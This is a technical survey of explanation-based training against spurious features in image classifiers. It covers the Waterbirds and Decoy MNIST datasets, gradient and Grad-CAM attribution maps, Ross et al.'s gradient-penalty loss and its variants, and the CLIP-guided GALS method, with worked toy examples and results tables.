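# Using Explanations and Language to Train Neural Networks Away from Spurious Features

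## How networks come to rely on the wrong features, and what an explanation is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes. Most current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with millions of adjustable weights. Engineers collect labelled pictures, measure the network's average error on them, and adjust the weights step by step until the error is small, without writing down a rule that separates the classes. This plain training usually works well on new pictures of the same kind, but it doesn't constrain which parts of a picture the network uses.

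Something that merely accompanies an object can predict the right answer about as well as the object itself does. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it, like the fingers in photographs of band-aids. A network that relies on a spurious feature has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

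Ordinary datasets contain many spurious features. Singla and Feizi studied 232 classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, and selected the five internal features of one network that contributed most to each class. Crowd workers judged 160 of these 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 of the classes had at least one. The classes came from the top and bottom of the accuracy ranking, so the proportion may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

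### Waterbirds

Much of the research uses an artificial dataset because its spurious feature is known exactly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from bird photographs that come with a pixel-level outline of each bird. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbirds", and all other species are "landbirds". In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, compared with half in the test set.

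In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used the same code to make a harder version, called Waterbirds-100, in which every training bird matches its background. The earlier version is called Waterbirds-95.

| Group | Waterbirds-95, training | Waterbirds-100, training | Test (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 2,255 |
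| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 642 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" when it is land correctly labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds-95 (3,498 + 1,057), or 95.0%. It gets the other 240 wrong, so its accuracy is 0% on both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. On Waterbirds-100, its accuracy is 100% on the training data but 50% on the test set.

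Average accuracy can hide this reliance on the background. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average test accuracy by the size of each group in the training data, and the background-only classifier would still get about 95% by that measure. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background that the network handles worst, is more informative, and it would be zero for this classifier.

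### Why the training loss does not separate bird from background

A toy model with two inputs illustrates the problem. The first input, x₁, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second, x₂, is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The classifier computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "waterbird" when f is positive. In Waterbirds-100 the two inputs are equal on every training image, so f is plus or minus (w₁ + w₂). The weights (2, 0), which use only the bird, therefore give the same outputs as (0, 2), which use only the background, and (1, 1), which use both. The training loss depends only on outputs and labels, so it is the same for all three.

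They differ on a waterbird on land, where f is 2, −2 and 0 respectively. Further training on matched images would not reveal this, and neither would a test set drawn the same way. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't help much, because w₁² + w₂² is smallest when the classifier relies equally on both features. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with pictures of stars and moons, in which each shape always appeared in a particular pair of corners. Their network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape.

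Using the bird instead of the background does work better on the 240 mismatched images in Waterbirds-95, but there are too few of them to affect an average much. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used fifty-layer image network, that had already learned from ImageNet. After one pass over the data, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what the background-only rule would give. After 300 passes it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but what it had learned about those 56 birds carried over only partly to new ones. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

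A loss that is indifferent between bird and background would not by itself explain why the background so often wins. Recent theory suggests that the order of learning matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a 2026 paper of that title, proves for a simplified network that the part handling the spurious feature grows faster early in training whenever

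$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and the core feature. If α is read as the share of training images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, Waterbirds-95 gives 2α − 1 = 0.9, and a background signal about 11% stronger than the bird signal is enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network in which the true rule requires combining inputs while the spurious one is linear. There the spurious feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. Both results concern small idealised models, though the one-pass figures from Waterbirds look a lot like what they predict.

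The plain-training baseline varies between experiments. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-95, but with different training settings, and got a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, fifteen points above the earlier figure. When they removed the mismatched training images, accuracy fell to 33.4%. A reported gain of a few points therefore means little unless the baseline comes from the same experiment.

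Group-based methods such as Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks, minimise the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. This requires a label for the spurious feature (land or water) on every training image. These methods also need some mismatched images. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, Group DRO reached 82.2% worst-group accuracy with mismatched images and 27.6% without them.

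### Two ways to compute an attribution map

The methods in the following sections instead work on an explanation of the network's prediction. This is usually an attribution map, a heat map that scores each part of the input by its importance to the prediction. There are many ways to compute one, and two recur throughout this literature.

The input gradient is the simpler. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the score of class c for an image I is a weighted sum of its pixels. The size of a pixel's weight is then a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

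$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The vector w has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, and each entry measures how fast the class score changes when that channel's value changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute weight updates during training, computes all the entries in one backward pass. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry and keep the largest of the three values at each pixel.

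In the toy model, the input gradient is (w₁, w₂). It differs between the three classifiers that the training loss could not separate, which is the basic reason to think a constraint on explanations could help. For real networks, the gradient is a cruder measure because it describes only the effect of tiny changes. As Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) note in *Right for the Right Reasons*, it can also be uninformatively small when the network is already very sure of its answer. A network may depend heavily on a lake even though no slight change to the lake's pixels would move the score.

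Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works deeper inside the network. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still keep a rough record of position. Grad-CAM uses the last of these layers. Call its feature maps Aᵏ and the score for class c, before conversion to a probability, yᶜ. The method first computes the gradient of yᶜ with respect to every cell of every feature map, and averages it over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map:

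$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The last step keeps only the regions with positive values, which support class c, because negative values probably belong to other classes. The result is smooth and easy to read, but coarse. For a ResNet-50 with 224 × 224 pixel images, the grid is 7 × 7, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and a small bird may fill only a few cells.

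Selvaraju and colleagues also used their maps to find a shortcut. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images per class from a search engine. It did well on further search results but reached only 82% on the test set, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The maps revealed the problem, and the researchers fixed it with better data. Explanation-based training tries to correct the network using the maps themselves, which is a more demanding use of them.

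### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the prediction depends on, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because anyone able to judge faithfulness would already know how the network reached its answer and would not need the explanation. If a network classifies a bird by the water around it, a faithful map that highlights the water will look wrong to people, who will find a misleading map that highlights the bird more convincing.

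The pointing game, a common test of attribution maps, falls on the plausible side of this line. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it. The tester takes the highest point of the map for a given class and counts a hit if it lies inside the annotated object, so that

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}.$$

The annotation records where the object is, but the network may rely on other parts of the image. A low score on Waterbirds could come from a bad map, or from an accurate map of a network that uses the background. Unless there is separate reason to trust the map, a high score doesn't show that the network uses the bird.

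Testing an explanation's faithfulness requires changing the input or the network. One approach is to cover patches of the image and record how much the class score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues compared such occlusion results with Grad-CAM over 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that modifies the gradient to get sharper pictures, scored 0.168, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two, scored 0.261. These results support their conclusion that their maps are more faithful than the earlier ones, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation, and occlusion is an imperfect reference too.

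*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a more basic requirement. If an experimenter replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, its attribution maps should change, because the network no longer computes the same thing. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the 2018 experiments found that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the network's weights, although one of these methods had the best occlusion score in another paper. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) then showed that the outcome depends on the images used, and that Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both pass a modified version of the test.

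No test seems to settle whether an explanation method is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies the network and must lose information. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. Training raises the narrower question of whether an explanation map stays faithful while the optimiser is working to change it.

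### Putting the explanation into the training objective

Most of the methods share one form of objective. For training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, a network f with weights θ, an explanation E and some extra information mᵢ about what matters in the image, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(E(f_\theta, x_i), m_i\big).$$

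The left-hand term is the ordinary task loss. The right-hand term is the explanation loss, which penalises attribution in the wrong places or rewards it in the right ones, and λ sets how much it counts. In the toy model, a penalty of λw₂² on the gradient for the background gives (2, 0) a lower loss than (1, 1) or (0, 2), which breaks the tie. The explanation has to be differentiable with respect to the weights. Both recipes above already contain a gradient, so each training step computes a gradient of a gradient, which takes more computation.

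Ross and colleagues penalised input gradients in regions marked irrelevant. Their premise was that if explanations faithfully describe a network's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change that behaviour. If the explanations aren't faithful, the optimiser can lower the explanation loss while the network still relies on the shortcut. For example, a network might become less sensitive to small changes in the background but still depend on large ones. With Grad-CAM, each cell in the last layer draws on a wide area of the image, so the cells over the bird could contain information from the background.

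The extra information mᵢ can come from a mask that a person draws around the relevant or irrelevant pixels, a looser bounding box, a sentence such as "a photo of a bird", or a list of concepts that belong to the class. Masks are precise, but somebody has to draw one for each image. A sentence covers the whole dataset but contains no locations, so using it to supervise a heat map requires a model that connects words with places in an image.

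Often that model is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) present in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Given a batch of N matching pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. Each batch held 32,768 true pairs. CLIP can then classify images without further training. A user writes a description of each class, and the model picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. Because the similarity score is differentiable, Grad-CAM can also use it to produce a heat map for a phrase.

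CLIP is worse at classifying birds than a network trained for the task. Roder and Schweighofer report a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% when CLIP classifies Waterbirds directly, and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model that they instructed to ignore the background. Both are below the 74.9% they got from plain training on Waterbirds-95. Methods that take their maps from CLIP use it only to locate the bird, which is easier than deciding whether it is a waterbird.

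## Penalising gradients in regions marked irrelevant: digits with a decoy

Most explanation losses derive from one that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017. It penalises the input gradient, the simpler of the two attribution maps, only on the inputs that a person has marked for the network to ignore. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, a master's thesis that extends the 2017 paper, Ross (2018) traces input-gradient penalties to double backpropagation, a 1992 method that shrinks the gradient on every input to help a network generalise.

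### The loss and its three terms

Take N training examples with D inputs each (for an image, the pixel values) and K classes. The mask is a table A of zeros and ones, in which A_nd = 1 means that input d should not matter for example n. For example n, let q_n be the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and let s_n be the sum of the log probabilities that it gives to all K classes. With θ for the network's weights, training minimises

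$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\log q_n}_{\text{classification error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2}_{\text{explanation loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2}_{\text{size of weights}}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification error, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The middle term, the explanation loss, squares the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to each input marked irrelevant and sums the results. Unmarked inputs add nothing to this term because their A is zero. The last term is the ordinary penalty on large weights.

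Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradient on relevant inputs instead, but decided against it. When a network's prediction is confident, a slight change to a relevant pixel should often make little difference, so a small gradient there can be correct. Nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant input is zero.

Each example has its own row in the mask, so the marked region can move from image to image. An example that nobody has annotated has a row of zeros and affects only the other two terms. Because people draw masks imprecisely, Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty, which leaves the marked inputs in place but discourages the model from relying on them. They did not compare this with deleting the marked inputs, so it is unclear how much of their improvement comes from the gradient penalty and how much from the information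 in the mask.

λ₁ is hard to set because engineers normally choose the value with the best accuracy on held-out data, and networks that use the shortcut score well if that data has the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their tests, a tenfold error made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ outweighed the classification error and left the network guessing at random. They used λ₁ = 1,000 in most experiments.

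### A worked example with two inputs

Logistic regression, the simplest classifier that outputs a probability, shows what the penalty does. Let x₁ be the true feature and x₂ the decoy, and let the probability of the positive class be

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}.$$

The summed log probabilities are log p + log(1 − p). Their derivative with respect to x₂ is (1 − 2p)w₂, so with the decoy marked as irrelevant the penalty for one example is

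$$\big((1-2p)\,w_2\big)^2.$$

Consider a positive example with x = (1, 1), and compare a classifier that leans on the decoy with one that mostly ignores it.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | p | Cross-entropy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 8.4 |
| (3, 0.3) | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.08 |

Going by the cross-entropy alone, plain training slightly prefers the classifier that leans on the decoy. Any λ₁ above about 0.002 reverses the preference.

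The example also suggests why Ross and colleagues got their best results with log probabilities. The gradient of p itself with respect to x₂ is p(1 − p)w₂, which shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident. For the weights (1, 3) its square is 0.003, so a penalty on it would be tiny even when a confident classifier relies on the decoy.

The log version can also miss a network's reliance on the decoy. At p = 0.5 the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the penalty is zero however large the weights are. With weights (3, 3) and x = (1, −1), for example, the two features cancel out and the penalty is zero, even though the decoy counts for as much as the true feature. With more classes, the same thing happens wherever the network gives every class an equal probability. It does little harm in this example because the same weights incur a penalty of 8.9 at x = (1, 1), and a training set full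 of matched examples would contain many such points.

### The premise that explanations are faithful

Ross and colleagues base their method on the idea that if explanations are faithful, constraining them constrains the network. Explanations are faithful in logistic regression because the weight w₂ determines both the gradient at a point and the effect of changing the decoy completely. Away from p = 0.5, a small gradient therefore means a small effect.

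A network's output can depend heavily on x₂ even where its gradient in x₂ is close to zero. One example replaces the linear score with f = x₁ + 3 tanh(10x₂), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At x = (1, 1) the score is 4, as with the weights (1, 3), but the slope in x₂ is below one millionth, so the penalty is practically zero. Changing x₂ to −1 still lowers the score to −2 and flips the answer. Training on the penalty could even encourage such flat spots, since flattening the function around the training examples is one way to reduce the penalty.

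Ross and colleagues call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model", but also describe them as first-order explanations. The gradients are faithful only in that first-order sense, and the method's premise requires more than that. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, add that an imperceptible change to an image can drastically alter its gradient map while the prediction stays the same. The third term of the loss helps by keeping the weights small, which makes the function smoother. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows that the gradient penalty depends heavily on such smoothing.

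### Colours, flowers and digits

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on three small problems with known shortcuts, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. The first was an artificial set of 5 × 5 pixel images in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share one colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour from one another. In class 2, neither is true. Either rule alone classifies every image, and with plain training the network learned the corner rule each time, whatever its random starting weights.

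When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the rule based on the top row. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every batch (the group of examples used for a single weight update) contained some of them. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

Their evidence for the switch is weaker than it looks, because they measured the share of the largest gradients that fell on the corners and on the top row, and the loss acts directly on those gradients. Accuracy doesn't show which rule the network uses, since both rules classify every test image correctly. A further run gives some indirect support. When they penalised both regions, accuracy fell to chance, but they warn that this took a penalty high enough to make the accuracy figure misleading.

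The second problem, Iris-Cancer, allows a proper test of behaviour. Ross and colleagues joined four flower measurements from the Iris dataset to 30 features of breast tumours, pairing them so that the flower species always matched the tumour class. The combined table had only 100 rows, so they averaged results over 350 random train-test splits. Accuracy was 92% with all the features and 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. After training with those four inputs marked as irrelevant, accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them.

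Iris-Cancer also provides a small check on whether explanations are faithful to the network. LIME, which perturbs an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses, found only one important feature. That feature belonged to the tumour data, even though removing the flower measurements lowered accuracy by eleven points. Input gradients did identify the flower measurements. They are also much faster to compute, which matters when every training step needs new explanations. On the digit images described next, each explanation took 45 microseconds with input gradients and 1.54 seconds with LIME.

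The best-known of the three problems is Decoy MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixel images. Ross and colleagues added a 4 × 4 grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training set, the square's brightness is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so it ranges from white for a 0 to nearly black for a 9. In the test set, the brightness is random.

On ordinary MNIST, the network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test set. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test set. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network had evidently learned something about the digits as well as the squares. With the squares marked as irrelevant in the training images, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the result on ordinary MNIST. The paper shows this last result in a chart and doesn't give the exact number.

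Other groups have since repeated the experiment and reported numerical results. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used a convolutional network and averaged over thirty runs. Ghitu and colleagues also reported accuracy on the group of images where it was lowest.

| Experiment on Decoy MNIST | Plain training | With the 2017 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 55% | about 96% |
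| Rieger and colleagues | 60.1% | 99.0% |
| Ghitu and colleagues, average | 63.9% | 92.2% |
| Ghitu and colleagues, worst group | 22.4% | 85.4% |

The rows use different networks and settings, so they are not comparable with one another, but each shows a large gain. Unlike the colour experiment, they all measure the network's behaviour once the decoy is uninformative, and on this task constraining the gradient clearly changed that behaviour.

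The task is easy for the method, though, because the squares are small, they sit in the corners away from the digit, and the experimenter knows exactly where each one is. Rieger and colleagues also tried ColorMNIST, in which every digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in the test set. Plain training and the 2017 loss both scored 0.2%. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask can separate them. Rieger and colleagues' own method, which can penalise the contributions of single pixels but not those of groups, reached 31.0%.

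The 2017 loss also failed to help them on photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the benign cases have a coloured patch next to the lesion. On test images without patches, AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one) fell from 0.87 under plain training to 0.75 under the 2017 loss. This may be due more to limited computing resources than to the idea itself. Differentiating a gradient more than doubles the memory needed, and they had to use batches of 16 images and could not tune the settings widely.

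### Looking for another explanation when nobody has a mask

Often nobody knows in advance which inputs are spurious. For this case Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation, which builds the masks from the network's own gradients. It starts with an empty mask, A₀ = 0, and trains a network in the normal way. It then marks every input whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one for that example, trains a new network with those inputs penalised, and repeats:

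$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cup M_c\big[\nabla_x f_{\theta_t}\big],$$

where M_c is the marking step and θ_t are the weights from round t. With c = 0.67, each round typically marks 2–5% of the inputs. The search ends when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. The outcome is a series of networks that are about equally accurate for different reasons, and an expert chooses among them.

On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had nothing left to use, and its explanations were noise. On Iris-Cancer, later rounds had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy, as the gradients on the flower measurements shrank. On Decoy MNIST, a single extra round brought test accuracy back to normal, although no one had marked the squares as irrelevant. By the last round, however, some networks had started to use the squares again.

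The procedure saves the work of drawing masks, but someone still has to choose the right network. Ross and colleagues could tell which round was best because the shortcut did not work in their test sets. In practice, an expert would have to judge by the explanations, and might pick a network whose maps look sensible (plausibility) but do not reflect how it makes its predictions (faithfulness).

Ross describes a case in which the search fails altogether. Suppose that one class lies entirely in the upper right quarter of a plane and the other in the lower left. Either a vertical or a horizontal boundary would separate them, but networks tend to learn a diagonal one that uses both coordinates. The first round then marks every input, and later rounds have no alternative to find. The bird classifier with weights (1, 1) is in the same situation because it relies equally on bird and background.

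His remedy is to train several networks at once and penalise any similarity between their gradients. For two networks with gradients v and w on the same example, the extra term is

$$\text{sim}(v,w) = \frac{(v^\top w)^2}{(v^\top v)(w^\top w)+\epsilon},$$

with a tiny ε to avoid division by zero. This is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. Two copies of the (1, 1) classifier score 1, the maximum, while the pair (2, 0) and (0, 2) scores 0. With this term, two networks trained together on the plane found one boundary each, at right angles to one another.

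### Constraining influence functions instead

An input gradient treats the trained network as fixed. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, argue that a correction should also take into account how the network came to be that way. They turn to influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a trained model would differ if one of its training examples had been slightly different. The effect of changing a training example z on the loss for a test example is approximately

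$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last factor measures how the weight update from z would change if z's pixels changed. The inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts this into a change in the final weights. The first factor converts that change into a change in the test loss.

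Shao and colleagues simplify this by dropping the first factor, because the test set isn't available during training, and replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving it out. The result is a score for how strongly each pixel affects the weight updates. They multiply this score by the ordinary input gradient and the mask, square the product, and use that in place of the middle term of the 2017 loss.

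The change does not fix the weakness in the premise. The new penalty contains the input gradient as a factor, so it is zero wherever that gradient is zero, and the tanh example would still go unpenalised. The mask can contain −1 as well as 0 and 1, and Shao and colleagues intend −1 to encourage the use of a feature. But the formula as printed squares the mask along with everything else, so −1 and 1 have the same effect.

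On Decoy MNIST, the influence version learned to ignore the squares in fewer passes over the data, but each pass took longer, and training took nine minutes compared with seven for the 2017 loss. Shao and colleagues then tried two sets of photographs with VGG-16, a large convolutional network. One contained horses and dogs, and the network had learned to use a source tag printed on some of the pictures. The other contained healthy and diseased leaf tissue, and the network relied on the background. After training, they scrambled either the pixels marked irrelevant or all the others. A network that has learned the right features should do well when the irrelevant pixels are scrambled and badly when the others are.

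| Test images | Plain training | 2017 loss | Influence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, marked pixels scrambled | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs, other pixels scrambled | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves, marked pixels scrambled | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves, other pixels scrambled | 70% | 54% | 51% |

The leaf results favour the influence version, although 62% is a modest accuracy for a choice between two classes. On the animal photographs, the influence version scored highest with the tag scrambled, but it also got 76% with everything except the tag scrambled, slightly more than plain training. By that measure, the 2017 loss did more to stop the network from using the tag. Shao and colleagues also warn that penalising an unfaithful map may prevent training from converging.

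### How researchers use the loss now

The 2017 loss is now used mainly as a baseline and as a model for newer methods. For example, Ghitu and colleagues penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each image, which directly addresses the problem of flat spots.

Another approach penalises gradients with respect to the network's internal activations instead of its input. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) apply it to medical images and heart recordings, where some spurious features, like a slight colour shift from one make of scanner, have no location that a person could mark. They compare the network's activations on examples with and without the artefact to find the direction in which the two groups differ. A loss called RR-ClArC then penalises gradients along that direction. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut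 Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), RR-ClArC usually ranked second among the correction methods compared, but it was hard to tune. The search covered penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million, and in one experiment with imperfect group labels the selection procedure failed to select a network that would have done well.

Penalising input gradients cannot remove every shortcut. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, study programs that grade learners' spoken English and give too much credit for long answers. The input to these programs is a transcript or a sound recording, not the answer's length, so there is no gradient with respect to length to penalise. Gao et al. instead penalise the correlation between predicted scores and answer length, which involves no explanation.

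*Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses the same kind of objective but cautions that overlap between a map and a human mask does not establish what the network relies on. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested losses on attribution maps using pictures of clothing with several kinds of planted shortcut. The losses improved the maps' agreement with the masks by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6.

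## Turning a sentence into a heat map: birds on the wrong background

The 2017 loss works only if somebody has marked the irrelevant pixels in the training images, which is easy for a grey square in a corner but slow for thousands of photographs. Petryk and colleagues replaced the hand-drawn masks with a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". Their method, GALS (Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification), uses CLIP to find the part of each training image that fits the phrase, then penalises the classifier's gradients everywhere else.

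CLIP could classify the birds itself, but "landbird" and "waterbird" are rare words on the web, and the background skews its predictions too. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that one version of CLIP recognised 88.5% of landbirds on land but only 34.6% of landbirds on water. GALS therefore uses a ResNet-50, trained on the labels, to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds.

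### From the prompt to the penalty

The first three steps take place once, before training starts.

1. The user writes one or more short prompts. For Waterbirds, Petryk and colleagues used "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". CLIP's text encoder turns each prompt into a vector.
2. For every training image, the program computes the similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's vector, and applies Grad-CAM to that score. The similarity replaces the class score in the Grad-CAM formula, and the feature maps come from the last convolutional block of CLIP's image encoder. The result is a 7 × 7 grid.
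3. The program averages the grids from the two prompts to reduce noise, rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarges the grid to the 224 × 224 pixels of the image. Occasionally one prompt produces a grid of zeros, and then only the other one counts.
4. During training, the loss penalises the classifier's input gradient at each pixel in proportion to one minus the map.

For a batch of m images, let qᵢ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of image i, f its output, and M_ip the value of the enlarged CLIP map at pixel p. The loss is

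$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\log q_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i,p}\big(1-M_{ip}\big)\left|\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_{ip}}\right|.$$

This differs from the 2017 loss in two main ways. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1, so a pixel where the map is 0.9 still gets a tenth of the full penalty. The penalty also uses the absolute value of the gradient instead of its square. Petryk and colleagues tried both, along with values of λ from 1,000 to 100,000, and chose absolute values and λ = 10,000. CLIP is not used after training.

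Suppose the map for the two-input bird classifier f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is 0.8 on the bird and 0.1 on the background. The penalty is then 0.2|w₁| + 0.9|w₂|. It is 0.4 for the weights (2, 0), which use only the bird, 1.1 for (1, 1), and 1.8 for (0, 2), which use only the background. The map doesn't have to be accurate for the penalty to favour the bird, as long as it is higher on the bird than on the background. If CLIP gets the two the wrong way round, the penalty favours the background.

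The prompt only has to name the kind of thing the task is about, which Petryk and colleagues assume anyone building a classifier knows. It does not need to name the classes, because the labels already separate them, or the bias, because the penalty covers everything outside the highlighted region, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed. However, the penalty also discourages the use of helpful context, although a soft penalty leaves some room for it.

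### Scores on the two bird datasets

All the classifiers were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, and Petryk and colleagues trained each one ten times. They compared GALS with plain training, with class weighting, which gives errors on the rarer class more weight, and with the Attention Branch Network (ABN), which learns its own attention map without guidance. They also tested CLIP, both directly and with a simple classifier trained on its image vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average weights the four combinations of bird and background equally, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

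| Method | Waterbirds-95, average | Waterbirds-95, worst group | Waterbirds-100, average | Waterbirds-100, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, used directly | 73.2 | 43.5 | 73.2 | 43.5 |
| Classifier on CLIP's image vectors | 80.6 | 56.9 | 68.4 | 32.2 |
| Plain training | 86.9 | 73.1 ± 2.2 | 69.8 | 34.3 ± 7.3 |
| Class weighting | 86.7 | 73.7 ± 2.0 | 70.5 | 34.8 ± 6.7 |
| ABN | 86.0 | 65.0 ± 2.8 | 72.2 | 41.6 ± 6.8 |
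| GALS | 89.1 | 76.5 ± 2.4 | 79.7 | 56.7 ± 3.9 |

On Waterbirds-95, GALS beat the next-best method, class weighting, by 2.88 points on the worst group. This gain is only slightly larger than the spread between runs, but with ten runs per method its standard error is about one point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On Waterbirds-100, GALS beat ABN by 15.15 points and plain training by 22.4. Its worst-group accuracy there was still only 56.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

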